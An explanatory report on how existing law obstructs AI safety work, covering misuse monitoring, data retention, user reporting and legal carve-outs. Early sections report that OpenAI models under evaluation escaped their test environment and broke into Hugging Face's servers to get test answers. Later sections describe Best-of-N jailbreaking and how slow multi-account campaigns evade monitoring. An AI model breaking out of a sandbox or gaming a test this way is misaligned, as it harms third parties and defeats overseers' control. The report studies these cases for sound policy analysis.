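# How existing law obstructs AI safety work, and the exemptions proposed or in use

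## How can a law get in the way of AI safety work?

AI safety work is the effort to find, prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities, non-profit groups and government institutes do some of it too. Legislators wrote most of the law that affects this work before the work existed, to address other problems. Privacy law limits what companies may read and keep. Criminal law bans certain images and materials. Computer-access and copyright law restricts unauthorized access and copying, export controls keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, antitrust law prohibits competitors from colluding, and civil liability lets injured people recover money. These laws all have good reasons behind them, but any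 of them can also make it illegal, slow or expensive to find out whether an AI system is dangerous.

### Four safety practices

Monitoring for misuse means checking users' prompts and a model's answers for signs that someone is planning harm. It can lead to a hard decision about whether to report a user. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and their families allege that OpenAI's public-relations officials overrode its safety team, which had recommended referring the shooter's ChatGPT account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this.

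Testing includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output or behave badly. OpenAI (2026) described an evaluation of how well its models could break into computer systems. The company had reduced the models' usual refusals to see their full ability. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

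Sharing findings means passing them to others who can use them, across companies or borders. An article on export controls in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites a paper in *Science* by experts at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The experts exposed, and helped patch, weaknesses that AI had created in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

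Disclosing incidents means telling the public, a regulator or the people affected when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped its intended limits. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, as The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

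### Safety work and deployment

Most complaints about law and AI concern the cost of selling or using AI, rather than obstacles to safety work. In the autumn of 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to name federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development, deployment, and adoption", as summarised by ICLE, a law-and-economics research organisation. *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* (Khosla, Fisher and Randolph, 2025) called this "precisely the wrong question" at a time of public worry about unregulated AI. That objection has force against requests to remove protections so that products can spread faster, but much less against a request to let someone test those products.

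A law that obstructs the deployment of AI does not necessarily obstruct safety work. American lenders must give applicants their reasons for refusing credit, so a bank cannot easily leave the decision to a model whose reasoning nobody can explain. This rule obstructs deployment, and it protects the applicant. An export rule obstructs safety work if it keeps a developer in San Francisco from discussing certain biological information with a British expert who has come to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Relaxing the lending rule would mainly help the bank and the model's seller, whereas relaxing the export rule would help the people the model might otherwise have harmed, provided the expert is trustworthy and the information does not reach anyone who shouldn't have it.

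In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) recounts that Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it disabled the affected models worldwide. The government let a small set of vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the meantime, customers lost access to the models, and any outside researcher who had been testing them through ordinary access could not continue. The government could still describe the order as a safety measure, since Fortune (2026) reported that officials later held back an OpenAI model because it showed similar capabilities.

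Some obstacles to safety work do not come from law, so a legal exemption would not remove them. The Record reported that when Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack, the models' safety filters blocked the work, and the team turned to a model it could run itself. OpenAI fixed the problem by giving Hugging Face access with fewer restrictions.

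### Four ways a law obstructs

The simplest way a law can obstruct AI safety work is by prohibiting it. If someone tests whether an image model will produce sexual images of children, and it does, they have created material that the criminal law bans with little regard to motive. The United Kingdom created its testing defence for this situation. Without a provision like this, the test is illegal even if a prosecutor may choose not to pursue a well-intentioned tester.

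Other laws allow the act once the government has given permission, but waiting for permission can delay the work. US export law treats releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), which may need a licence. Lawfare's export-control article notes that many of the world's best biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or from EU countries. A developer usually wants their judgement before it releases a model, but if the licence arrives after the launch, they can only test a model that is already public.

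Unclear law can stop safety work that a court would probably allow. A company's lawyer who approves a legally doubtful project exposes the company to a lawsuit, while the benefit of a safer model goes largely to people outside the company, so the cautious choice is to reject the project. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful and useful conduct because the law is unclear or a lawsuit would be costly. Antitrust law is the usual example. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes "real concerns" inside the leading companies that working with competitors on safety may attract the attention of antitrust authorities.

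The heads of two of those companies have drawn different conclusions from antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". OpenAI's Sam Altman, quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), answered that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting. They may have had different activities in mind, which is part of the difficulty. However, a developer that pauses entirely on its own raises little antitrust concern because it has made no agreement with anyone, according to a Lawfare article on proposals to pause AI development.

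Finally, a law can allow safety work but make keeping records of it a legal risk. Civil suits often depend on what the defendant knew, and safety teams routinely record what the company knows. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case over the suicide of a young ChatGPT user, the complaint cites 377 of his messages that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged for self-harm content, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. The plaintiffs use that number to argue that OpenAI could have intervened and did not. A company without a moderation system would not have created this evidence, but the plaintiffs could have sued it for failing to monitor messages.

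The Hugging Face break-in also led to a lawsuit. Ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a public-interest law non-profit sued the company, claiming that it knew its agents were running out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The company's own statement had told the public that the models were its own. Such suits may lead companies to look less closely or write less down, though the suits alone don't show whether this happens. They also give a company a reason to act on what its monitors find.

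### Carve-outs, and whom they bind

A carve-out is any legal device that exempts a defined activity from a rule. Carve-outs vary considerably in strength, mostly because they bind different people.

| Device | What it does | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | States that a rule does not apply to a defined activity | Everyone who could enforce that rule, including private plaintiffs | Other laws, and the law of other countries |
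| Safe harbour | Promises no punishment or lawsuit for conduct that meets stated conditions | Whoever has made the promise; if a legislature made it, courts and enforcers too | Claims by anyone outside the promise; conduct that misses a condition |
| Affirmative defence | Clears an accused who raises and proves certain facts | The court that hears the case | Investigation, a charge or lawsuit, and the cost of a trial |
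| Licence exception | Permits a controlled export without an individual licence, on conditions | The agency that runs that set of export rules | Other export rules; the exporter's own mistakes about the conditions |
| Agency guidance | Explains how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it | In practice the agency itself, until it changes its mind | Courts, other agencies and private plaintiffs |
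| Evidentiary privilege | Keeps certain documents or statements out of evidence | Courts and the parties before them | The underlying facts, if a plaintiff can prove them another way |

The right solution depends on the obstacle. If getting a licence takes too long, a licence exception can help. If people fear that a candid incident report will be used against them in court, a legal privilege can keep it out. If the law prohibits the work outright, a legislature can create an exemption or an affirmative defence, but cautious institutions will much prefer the exemption. A university's lawyers, for example, worry about a researcher being arrested as well as convicted, and an affirmative defence helps only against conviction. Similarly, a company can include a safe harbour in its terms, promising not to sue researchers who probe its model, but it cannot promise that prosecutors won't bring charges.

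Guidance is the easiest remedy for unclear law, since an agency can issue it without waiting for a legislature. A Lawfare article on antitrust and safety cooperation sets out the American options. Congress could create safe harbours, or copy the antitrust exemption that already covers companies sharing information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could "reinstate and update" guidance, so that companies doing honest safety research could expect to be judged under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But a new administration can withdraw its predecessor's guidance, as the need to reinstate it shows. Guidance also does not stop private plaintiffs, who can sue without an agency's approval. In September 2026, paying subscribers sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement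 to slow down.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims that a law obstructs safety work range from well documented to barely supported, so it helps to sort them by type of evidence.

The weakest evidence that a law obstructs safety work is the law's text. Anyone can check whether a statute's wording covers a safety practice, and if it does, the risk is real on paper, but statutes cover many things that nobody prosecutes. Enforcement or litigation is better evidence, because it shows that a regulator, a prosecutor or a private party has been willing to use the rule against a safety practice or something close to it. A judgment is stronger evidence than a newly filed complaint, which proves only that someone was prepared to sue.

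The strongest grade of evidence is a documented change in conduct, such as a test that a developer cancelled or a finding that it withheld because of the law. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June 2026 is unusually good evidence of this kind because it was public, dated, costly to the company and traceable to one order, though it most directly documents lost deployment. Such clear evidence is rare because a company that drops a test on legal advice seldom publishes the advice, and a test that never happened leaves little record. A company may also drop a test to save money and claim that legal advice was the reason. Reports of "concerns" inside the companies fall short of all three grades, but investigators can use them as leads.

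### Is safety a pretext?

A sceptical reading is that companies talk about safety to get relief from regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) develops this reading most fully. It borrows a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the designers of file-sharing networks used code to reduce the burden of copyright law. Yew and Judge find that AI companies use protective technologies in two ways, one of which is avoidance, where a technology moves an activity outside an existing rule. For example, in 2018 Google and Mastercard shared encrypted data to link online advertisements to purchases in shops. Google argued that the encryption kept it and its partners from seeing personally identifiable information, the category on which many privacy laws depend.

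The other is change, in which a technology influences rules that legislators have not yet written. Their main example is the evaluation of AI models. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support binding law. In Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI, Amodei wrote that the science's being so new was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary commitments look more respectable, so legislators can put off binding law again.

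Yew and Judge write about technologies rather than exemptions, and they do not claim that these technologies fail to protect anyone. But their argument also applies to exemptions, because a company can argue for lighter regulation by saying that the law stops it from testing its models, just as it can by saying that it already tests them. One of their cases is similar. Google urged the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final Act exempts it, with exceptions. Other critics have made the charge directly about antitrust. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he proposes to slow.

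The best reply is that a legal obstacle can exist whatever a company's motive for reporting it, and that people with nothing to sell report some of the same obstacles. Academics who test commercial models have asked the companies that make them for legal protection. British child-protection charities supported the testing defence. On antitrust, even the subscribers who sued the AI companies say that the law forbids rivals from agreeing on a slowdown.

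This reply is stronger for some obstacles than for others. Where the only witnesses are companies that would gain from an exemption, the case for it has to rest more on the text of the rule and the record of conduct. A real obstacle also doesn't justify whatever relief a company asks for. For example, rival developers may well need legal protection to exchange the results of dangerous-capability tests, but a legislature can provide it without letting them agree on prices.

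## Do privacy laws limit how developers watch for misuse?

Privacy law generally lets a developer check conversations for misuse, but it limits what the developer may keep and for how long. The main privacy statutes in the United States and the European Union don't set a fixed retention period. Developers chose the 30-day periods that are now common. Some business customers have negotiated zero data retention contracts, under which the developer stores neither their prompts nor the answers. So far, these contracts have changed monitoring more visibly than any privacy regulator has.

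### What monitoring needs to store

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, automated systems that score each prompt and answer for signs of harm. A classifier needs the text only while the model is responding, so it works even if the developer deletes the text immediately afterward. It can catch an explicit request for nerve-agent instructions.

Classifiers that see one exchange at a time are much worse at catching an attack made of many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. A single variation may look like an oddly worded question, so a system can recognize the attack only if it still has the earlier requests when later ones arrive.

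Human review takes longer because a reviewer may not reach a flagged conversation for days, and needs the surrounding messages to tell whether the user is writing a crime novel or planning to poison someone. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can open retained conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Developers store data longest for linking accounts. They compare account records (payment cards, network addresses, login times) and enough of the content to see that several accounts are pursuing the same aim. The same comparison can expose a thief using a company's stolen login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such theft as hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

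To see how much the storage period matters, suppose a group planning to break into a water utility uses eight accounts, one a week. It sends 30 requests from each account in a single day, then abandons it. One account asks how a certain pump controller works, another asks for help fixing a network scanner, and none of the 240 requests is alarming by itself. The developer's system raises an alarm when it can link six accounts to the same target, because a lower threshold would flag too many engineering students.

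If the developer keeps data for a year, the alarm comes on day 36, when the group opens its sixth account, and investigators can read all 180 requests made so far. If the developer keeps data for 30 days, it has already deleted the first account's requests by then. The system never has data from more than five of the accounts at once, so it raises no alarm. With zero retention, the developer runs the classifier on each request as it arrives, then discards the text. It might still notice that one card paid for two accounts, but it could not look up the requests from either.

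The attackers' pace and the developer's threshold matter as much as the storage period. If the group opened two accounts a week instead, a 30-day system would find the sixth in the third week. If the developer lowered its threshold to five accounts, it would catch even the slow campaign on day 29, but it would also get more false alarms. It could also delete the text after 30 days but keep a short label for a year, such as "asked about pump controllers". It would then detect most of what it otherwise would have missed while storing far less, although a label attached to someone's account is still personal data.

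### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. For misuse monitoring, the likely basis is "legitimate interests", which applies only if the developer has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the users' own interests and rights do not override it.

One of the GDPR's recitals accepts network and information security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read the binding articles. This one's examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping the spread of malicious code. It fits a developer looking for stolen logins or attacks on its own systems. It fits less well when a user wants help making a pathogen, because the danger is to other people rather than a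 network. However, the article on legitimate interests also covers the interests of third parties, so a developer can argue that it is protecting possible victims without relying on the recital.

The developer still has to show that the monitoring is necessary. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that network security could be a legitimate interest, but told a German court to check whether Meta needed data from outside its social network for that purpose. A developer would probably face the same question about each kind of data in its logs.

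Three principles then govern the logs. Purpose limitation requires the developer to say why it collects data and bars it from reusing the data in an incompatible way, so it cannot freely use safety logs for advertising. Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires, and storage limitation forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than necessary. A developer may still keep data for a long time if it can show a need. For example, evidence that serious campaigns run for ten weeks would support keeping ten weeks of data. Keeping everything for two years in case it proves useful is harder to justify, and a developer doing so would be better off keeping labels or only the flagged conversations.

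The hardest rule for monitoring is the GDPR's prohibition on processing special-category data, which includes data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. People tell chatbots about all of these. The listed exceptions include explicit consent and substantial public interest, though the second needs a basis in EU or national law. Legitimate interests is not a listed exception. In the Meta case, the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk has a particular problem because it is designed to infer something about the user's health. Data about criminal offences has its own restrictions, which arguably apply to a label such as "suspected fraudster".

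EU legislators may loosen some of these limits. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says a proposed new Article 88c would confirm legitimate interests as a lawful basis for developing and operating AI systems, and the same package would amend the article on special-category data. "Operating" could well include monitoring, though much of the argument has been about training. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) set out the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and streamline AI training. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the change "massive loopholes for AI" and "digital expropriation". That objection is weaker against monitoring than against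 training, but a clause broad enough to cover both would invite it, so anyone who wants to help safety work specifically could ask for a narrower one.

The United Kingdom has already enacted a narrower exemption. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that processes personal data for a "recognised legitimate interest", such as preventing crime or safeguarding vulnerable people, does not have to weigh that interest against the user's. It must still show that the processing is necessary and comply with the separate rules on special-category data.

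### Wiretap law in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of communications, but several exceptions help developers. Interception is normally legal if one party consents. When someone types a message to ChatGPT, OpenAI is arguably a party to the exchange, and the user has usually accepted terms that mention monitoring.

Another exception, for providers, lets a company that offers an electronic communication service intercept messages when this is a necessary part of running the service or protects the company's own "rights or property". That clearly covers a developer fighting fraud or attacks on its systems. It fits less well when the developer is looking for users who plan to poison someone, because the threat is to other people. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot is a communication service. Providers of voice services to the public cannot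 use the exception for random monitoring other than quality checks, a limit that might affect spoken conversations with a model. Reading stored logs is legally easier than intercepting messages, because the Stored Communications Act lets a provider look at what is on its own servers, though it separately limits sharing the contents with anyone else, including the police.

California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter. It requires the consent of everyone in the conversation and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. A party to a conversation cannot unlawfully eavesdrop on it, so many cases depend on whether a software vendor counts as part of the business the customer was talking to or as a third party listening in.

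In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google, whose AI customer-service product had processed the calls. Google argued that it was merely a tool of those companies. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that Google could be a third party if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had. That summer, another federal court in California let a similar claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI took phone orders for restaurants. Other judges have instead asked whether the vendor actually used the data for itself.

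These suits concern commercial recording, not misuse monitoring, and rulings at this stage only allow a claim to continue. But the same reasoning could apply to a developer whose model runs inside another company's chatbot. If the developer stores those chats to look for misuse, it is using them for its own purpose, and the person chatting may never have heard of the developer. Clear notice from the company running the chatbot would solve much of the problem. Zero retention would too, but it would prevent the monitoring. In 2025 the California Senate passed a bill, SB 690, that would exempt recording for a "commercial business purpose". An exemption only for security and safety would be much narrower and would still let people sue over recordings made for marketing.

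The state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, is more permissive. It treats "security and integrity" as a legitimate business purpose and defines it to include resisting malicious or illegal actions and ensuring people's physical safety. This is broader than the network security covered by the GDPR's recital. A business can refuse a request to delete data that it reasonably needs for that purpose. But it must tell people how long it intends to keep their data, or how it decides, and may not keep the data longer than reasonably necessary.

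### A permission that lapsed

Scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material in the EU is an example of a safety practice that has depended on a temporary exemption. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. On 21 December 2020, a change in definitions brought messaging and web-based email services under the directive, so companies that had been scanning messages voluntarily could no longer rely on the GDPR alone. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary derogation (permission to depart from the directive), which it later extended to 3 April 2026.

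The Commission proposed extending the derogation by two years. The Parliament preferred a shorter extension, to August 2027, with a narrower scope. It could not agree on terms with the Council. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members then rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The derogation expired on 3 April.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Their legal position was doubtful. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, argues on its campaign page *EU Failure on Child Safety* that the law did not explicitly prohibit detection during the gap. But the legislators who restored the permission wrote that without it or an equivalent national law,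 providers could not lawfully rely on the GDPR to continue scanning.

The vote on restoring the permission was also close. According to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*, 314 members voted in July to reject the Council's text and 276 voted to keep it. Rejection at that stage needs a majority of all members, including those who do not vote, so the text survived. The Council adopted the new regulation on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*. It took effect on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028.

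IWF also provides a rare measurement of how legal uncertainty affects monitoring. In the first 18 weeks of the earlier gap, which began in late 2020, reports of child sexual abuse material from EU-based accounts fell by 58%. This is close to the strongest grade of evidence, a documented change in conduct, though IWF is campaigning for a permanent law. The 2026 gap is weaker evidence of obstruction because the four companies said they would continue monitoring regardless.

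The *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) probably does not apply to someone's chat with a model, because the directive covers services that carry messages between people. It is still the best guide to the conditions EU legislators would attach to a similar permission for AI developers. It requires the least intrusive technology available and a prior assessment of the risks to privacy. Tools that scan text may detect patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to determine what the messages are about. A person must confirm any newly found material before the company reports it, and companies must publish their error rates every year. The regulation excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

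Its storage rules would be the most awkward part for a developer. A provider may keep data on suspected abuse for up to 12 months, but it must immediately delete data in which it finds nothing suspicious. In the water-utility example, all 240 requests looked innocent when they arrived, so a developer under these rules would have deleted them all. A permission modelled on this one would help with harms that a scanner can recognise at once, but it would do little against slow campaigns.

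### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, by contrast, an American court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to preserve chats that might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles. Days later the court refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

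According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and business users of OpenAI's programming interface (API) who had no zero-retention agreement. It applied to deleted chats, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, and it did not affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

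The two sides agreed to end the preservation duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume deleting new data from 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving output from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

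OpenAI had to retain chats for months, with no benefit to safety. It kept them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and could use them only to meet its legal obligations. Its misuse investigators therefore could not look further back at anyone's behaviour than before, even though users could no longer delete what they had written.

The case also showed that a court can order a developer to hand over the logs it stores. In January 2026 District Judge Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court considered users' privacy and found three safeguards sufficient: a smaller sample than the tens of billions of logs in existence, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties could use the logs. In March a magistrate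 judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling at the start of November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). A company deciding whether to let a developer store its prompts has to consider the risk of such an order.

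### What developers keep today

OpenAI and Anthropic both usually keep business customers' data for 30 days, but they treat zero retention differently. The table combines the companies' own pages with ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's consumer terms.

| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
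| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people from harm |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | No prompts or answers in those logs | Images flagged as possible child abuse; customers whom OpenAI moves to another arrangement |
| Claude consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review in training, even if the user has opted out |
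| Anthropic's most capable models, for businesses | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; temporary zero retention for some customers |

Google keeps data for different lengths of time depending on the type of data and the user's settings, according to its general policy as quoted by ConductAtlas.

Anthropic's storage rule for its strongest models took effect on 9 June 2026, with the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers with zero-retention agreements had to allow storage to use either model. Some refused, and in one case this safety measure obstructed an evaluation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning with secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it did not want to expose the questions.

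OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's prompts stay in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI the category and severity of any problem, but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share more.

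Anthropic announced a similar plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than three months after its retention rule began. It worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity, which the customer can store in its own cloud account, and send alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Fable 5.2 from November, keeps 30-day retention as the default, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention while they wait for the new system, but Anthropic can withdraw the offer.

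OpenAI's API terms also allow it to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under this arrangement, which OpenAI calls Safety Retention, it may store whatever its classifiers flag as a likely violation and have people read it. So both companies have concluded that their strongest models need monitoring over time, and both reserve the right to override a customer's preference.

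### Law or contract?

Statutes dictate very little about what data developers store. The clearest legal duty is the US requirement to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which is why OpenAI keeps flagged images for review even under zero retention. Anthropic offered customer-held storage because its customers asked for it, not because a privacy regulator ordered it to.

Some customers pass their own legal duties on to developers. Anthropic reports that many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If another company will hold their data, they may also have to notify all their clients and amend contracts. A developer that serves a business is usually a "processor" under the EU's GDPR, which means it handles data only on the customer's instructions. If it keeps logs for its own safety purposes, it becomes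 a "controller" for that use and needs its own legal basis.

An exemption for developers would therefore solve only part of the problem. Even if Congress allowed any developer to keep prompts for a year to detect misuse, a bank would still be bound by its promises to its clients. Customer-held storage addresses the bank's objection more directly, but it may weaken the monitoring. In the water-utility example, a system could link the eight accounts if they all belonged to one customer. If they belonged to eight businesses with separate logs, it could do so only if some useful information from each log was shared. Alerts to the customer's own staff work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, but poorly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply in either case.

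### The case against keeping more

Longer retention raises a privacy objection because nearly everyone whose messages a developer stores has done nothing wrong, and many have written about illnesses, marriages or legal troubles. The EU legislators who restored the scanning permission acknowledged that even voluntary scanning for child abuse interferes with the fundamental rights of every user. Stored conversations can leak, a court can order the developer to produce them, and the developer may find new uses for them. Anthropic says that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will, but such a promise protects people less than deletion does.

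Someone who thinks a stranger could read their question about an overdose might also decide not to ask a chatbot, or anyone. This harms safety as well as privacy, and storing conversations for longer increases the harm.

Customer-held storage strengthens the objection because European law permits only necessary processing. If a developer can detect campaigns without holding the text, holding it becomes harder to justify. For now the new systems are for businesses, such as a bank that keeps its logs under its own encryption keys. When someone on a free plan deletes a chat, it can take up to 30 days to disappear.

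Slow misuse campaigns can't be detected without stored data, and Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" in recent months. But its announcement does not give the number of campaigns the company found only because it had kept 30 days of data, or how many more it would have found with 90. If developers published such figures, regulators and customers could better judge whether 30 days is too long or too short.

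## When may a developer report a dangerous user?

US law generally lets a developer alert the police when it believes someone's life is in immediate danger, and lets it give another company details of the user's account. The law is much stricter about sharing what the user wrote. Deciding whether to report is hardest when a user seems dangerous but no attack seems close, a situation OpenAI faced in June 2025.

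### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. The previous June, she had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, setting off automated alerts, according to Israel National News's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Some OpenAI employees wanted to notify the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

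O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it then, because it found no "credible and imminent planning". CP24 (2026) reported that OpenAI's published policy had allowed referrals for an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which it also gave to the police.

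The letter mentions users' privacy but does not cite any law as the reason for the decision. Canadian privacy law would probably have allowed a report if the messages suggested a real danger, though violent fiction alone would not be enough. The main federal statute lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must then tell the user in writing. The company can also disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime someone is about to commit. British Columbia's privacy statute has a similar exception for compelling circumstances affecting health or safety.

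OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and reviewers can now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, means or time. Mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the new thresholds "cold comfort" for the families and asked for a national minimum standard for reporting, according to CP24 (2026).

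Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt someone, and to direct the user to human support, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The Epoch Times column *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which is critical of the bill, adds that section 51 would require referrals to the police. Later regulations would determine when a company should make a referral, according to Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*.

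OpenAI is also in court over what it disclosed after the shooting. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, and the province's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI has challenged an order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

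### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

The main American limit on reporting users is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. As printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), the Act generally forbids a company offering an electronic communication service to the public to "knowingly divulge" the contents of stored messages to anyone. A similar ban covers remote computing services, which store or process data for customers. Users can sue a provider that breaks these rules, although it has a defence if it relied in good faith on a document such as a warrant, according to slides from a Stanford course.

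The most important exception for safety work lets a provider give contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider doesn't have to be right about the danger. OpenAI's old threshold closely resembles this exception, so the Act may have influenced the policy, though the company has not said so. Under its new criteria, OpenAI accepts more uncertainty about an attack, but the statute's wording has not changed.

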